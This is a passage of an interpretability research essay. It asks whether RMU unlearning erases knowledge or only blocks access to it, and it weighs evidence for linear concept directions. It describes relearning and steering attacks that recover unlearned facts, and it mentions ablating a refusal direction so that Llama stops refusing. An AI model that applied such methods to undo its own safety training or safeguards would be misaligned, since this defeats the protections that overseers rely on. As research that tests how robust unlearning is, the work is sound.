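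Relearning is the more convincing test here, because the probe was applied before the layers that RMU edited. RMU had trained blocks 18 to 20 of the network's 28, counting from zero, so the first 18 blocks computed exactly what they had before, and a probe on them would have to give the same result as before unlearning. Probes at or after the edited layers can only show that the signal no longer reaches those layers.

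The unlearned models also gave the correct city a much lower probability than the never-taught model did, by a factor of about 3,000 (8 nats) for RMU. Part of this drop was general damage, since it also occurred for people no model had learned about, but the rest was specific to the forgotten people.

Kaleem treats this as a sign of suppression, and it suggests that the models still recognised those people. But it doesn't show that the models made the correct city in particular less likely. The RMU model ranked the correct city first 14.9% of the time, above the 8.3% expected from guessing, so it may have made all twelve cities less likely.

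These results come from small models, and RMU barely met the forgetting criterion in Qwen3 and failed to meet it in GPT-2, but other work is consistent with them. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) took models that had unlearned 18 concepts with RMU and fine-tuned them on paragraphs about those concepts. The paragraphs left out direct answers to the test questions, yet accuracy on those questions recovered, levelling off by the second pass through the text.

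High probe accuracy can be misleading too. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained to forget a class stopped predicting it almost at once, while probes on their inner layers could still identify it. But probes also did well on a model that had never been trained on the class. Similarity between classes may be enough to explain this, so probe results need to be compared with those from a model that never learned the class.

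### Recovery without retraining

Fine-tuning always leaves some doubt about whether a model has recovered knowledge or learned it again. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) avoided this doubt by using steering instead. They taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B facts about fictitious authors in five languages, then trained them to say "I don't know" when asked about 1% of the authors. This unlearning changed the activations mainly in the later layers. A single steering direction, computed from the change in activations, recovered 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma.

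A vector that is the same for every question can hardly supply a different answer to each, so most of the answers must have come from the weights. The training target here was a refusal, not a random vector, but Dang and colleagues got a similar result with random targets when they deleted the learned shift.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests why RMU is easy to undo. The input-dependent part of its gradient lies largely along the directions in which activations vary most, and later training easily reverses changes there. The paper's variant of RMU removes those directions from the activation before computing the forget loss. If this explanation is right, RMU made fragile changes to the model and the knowledge survived them.

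RMU may still erase some facts, especially any stored in the layers it trains. There is strong evidence that it blocks access to much of the knowledge rather than erasing it, but nobody has shown this for all of the knowledge.

### How much the reader contributes

When CLAS produced C++ along a random direction, everything it had learned about the task was in the sensing vector c, which computes the steering strength. It is fair to conclude that the direction itself has no meaning. But the strength is a linear function of the activation, so c can use only differences that the model already represents in a linearly readable form. The success of random directions in CLAS therefore depends on the kind of structure that the linear representation hypothesis describes.

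This reasoning fails when the reader is more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies causal abstraction, a framework for deciding whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher trains an invertible map φ from activations to new variables, some of which should correspond to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, copies those variables from one input to the other, converts the result back to activations with φ⁻¹ and lets the network finish. The test succeeds if the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

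Without restrictions on the map φ, any algorithm for a task provably matches any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations, so the map can identify the input from the activation and assign a new activation that leads to the required output.

Their experiments went further than the theorem. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a neural network as φ, the match was perfect even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer φ matched almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

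### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the same Pythia model, these came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own progress. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear representations, but that they cannot justify the preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task.

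Another reply is to require the map to generalise to new cases. The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make generalisation the main criterion. They connect the theorem to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system computes almost anything if nothing restricts the mapping. They accept the loose definition of implementation, but argue that a claim that a system implements a computation explains little unless it predicts what the system will do in new cases.

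Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of faces show the same relation, meaning that the faces match in both pairs or differ in both. If the child has a general algorithm for this, it should also work when one pair consists of arrows. A map fitted only to faces gives no basis for predicting that. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. They add that, as of 2025, nobody had found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model.

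However, linearity is not a sufficient safeguard. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two directions that the model does not connect. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output. Linking them makes the property appear to control the output. In Pythia-1B, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to determine whether the verb was singular or plural.

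CLAS does the same thing openly. Leaving out its constant term, the formula is

h + (c·h)v = (I + vcᵀ)h,

where I is the identity matrix. This is a linear map in which c reads the activation and v moves it. Training can connect the two even if v is random. The result shows what an experimenter can make the model do, but not that the model used this connection before.

Ablation provides a further check. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear map seemed to locate the carried digit in two-digit addition. Replacing that digit changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as the carry algorithm predicts. But deleting the two dimensions the map had found lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. After deleting random pairs of dimensions, accuracy averaged 99.12%. This suggests that the model hardly needed the supposed carry variable, but the result is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes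 compensate for a missing component.

In an earlier dispute over a special case, Makelov and colleagues (2024) argued that interventions can create an illusion by combining a direction that the output ignores with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also have a component that later layers ignore, so using such a component is not a fault in itself. This is the same point as in the v + v₀ argument, where an ignored component makes the vector ambiguous but doesn't make the rest of it meaningless.

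*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

### The best case for concept directions

Defenders of linear representations can cite effects that random directions did not produce. The Paris and Tokyo directions shifted the model's words in opposite ways, and ablating the refusal direction stopped Llama from refusing. A theory in which directions are interchangeable would have to explain why random directions lacked these effects and why the Paris and Tokyo directions had opposite ones.

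Some concept vectors also have effects that a simple formula predicts. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B toward five personas, including a narcissistic one and one that believes life has no meaning. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and varied both the steering strength m and the number N of example answers in the prompt. The answer that fitted the persona was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector that only made "yes" more likely would not have made persona-matching answers more likely overall.

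If the log-odds of the persona are a linear function of the activation, w·h + b, then adding md changes them by m(w·d), whatever the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues combined this with a term for the examples:

log-odds = am + b + γN^q,

where q is less than 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. They fitted the four constants a, b, γ and q to the model's average answers. On steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to become more likely than not.

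The same slope a worked for prompts with no examples and for prompts with more than a hundred. This is more informative than the straight line in m, which the first-order formula predicts for any short push. The gradient could have changed completely between such different prompts, but for this concept it apparently did not. A random control would have strengthened the case, but the experiments used only difference-of-means vectors.

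Some theory also addresses why such directions should arise. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives how training can produce representations in which a probe fitted in one context also works in another. It notes that probes in real networks seldom transfer as perfectly as simple theories predict, and that the trend toward transfer can reverse during training.

Bigelow and colleagues' experiments are the best case, but the formula broke down at large steering strengths, and steering typically worked in only one or a few layers. Steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini. The evidence supports the view that particular concepts are represented by approximately linear directions within a limited range of activations, and the success of random targets does not contradict this.
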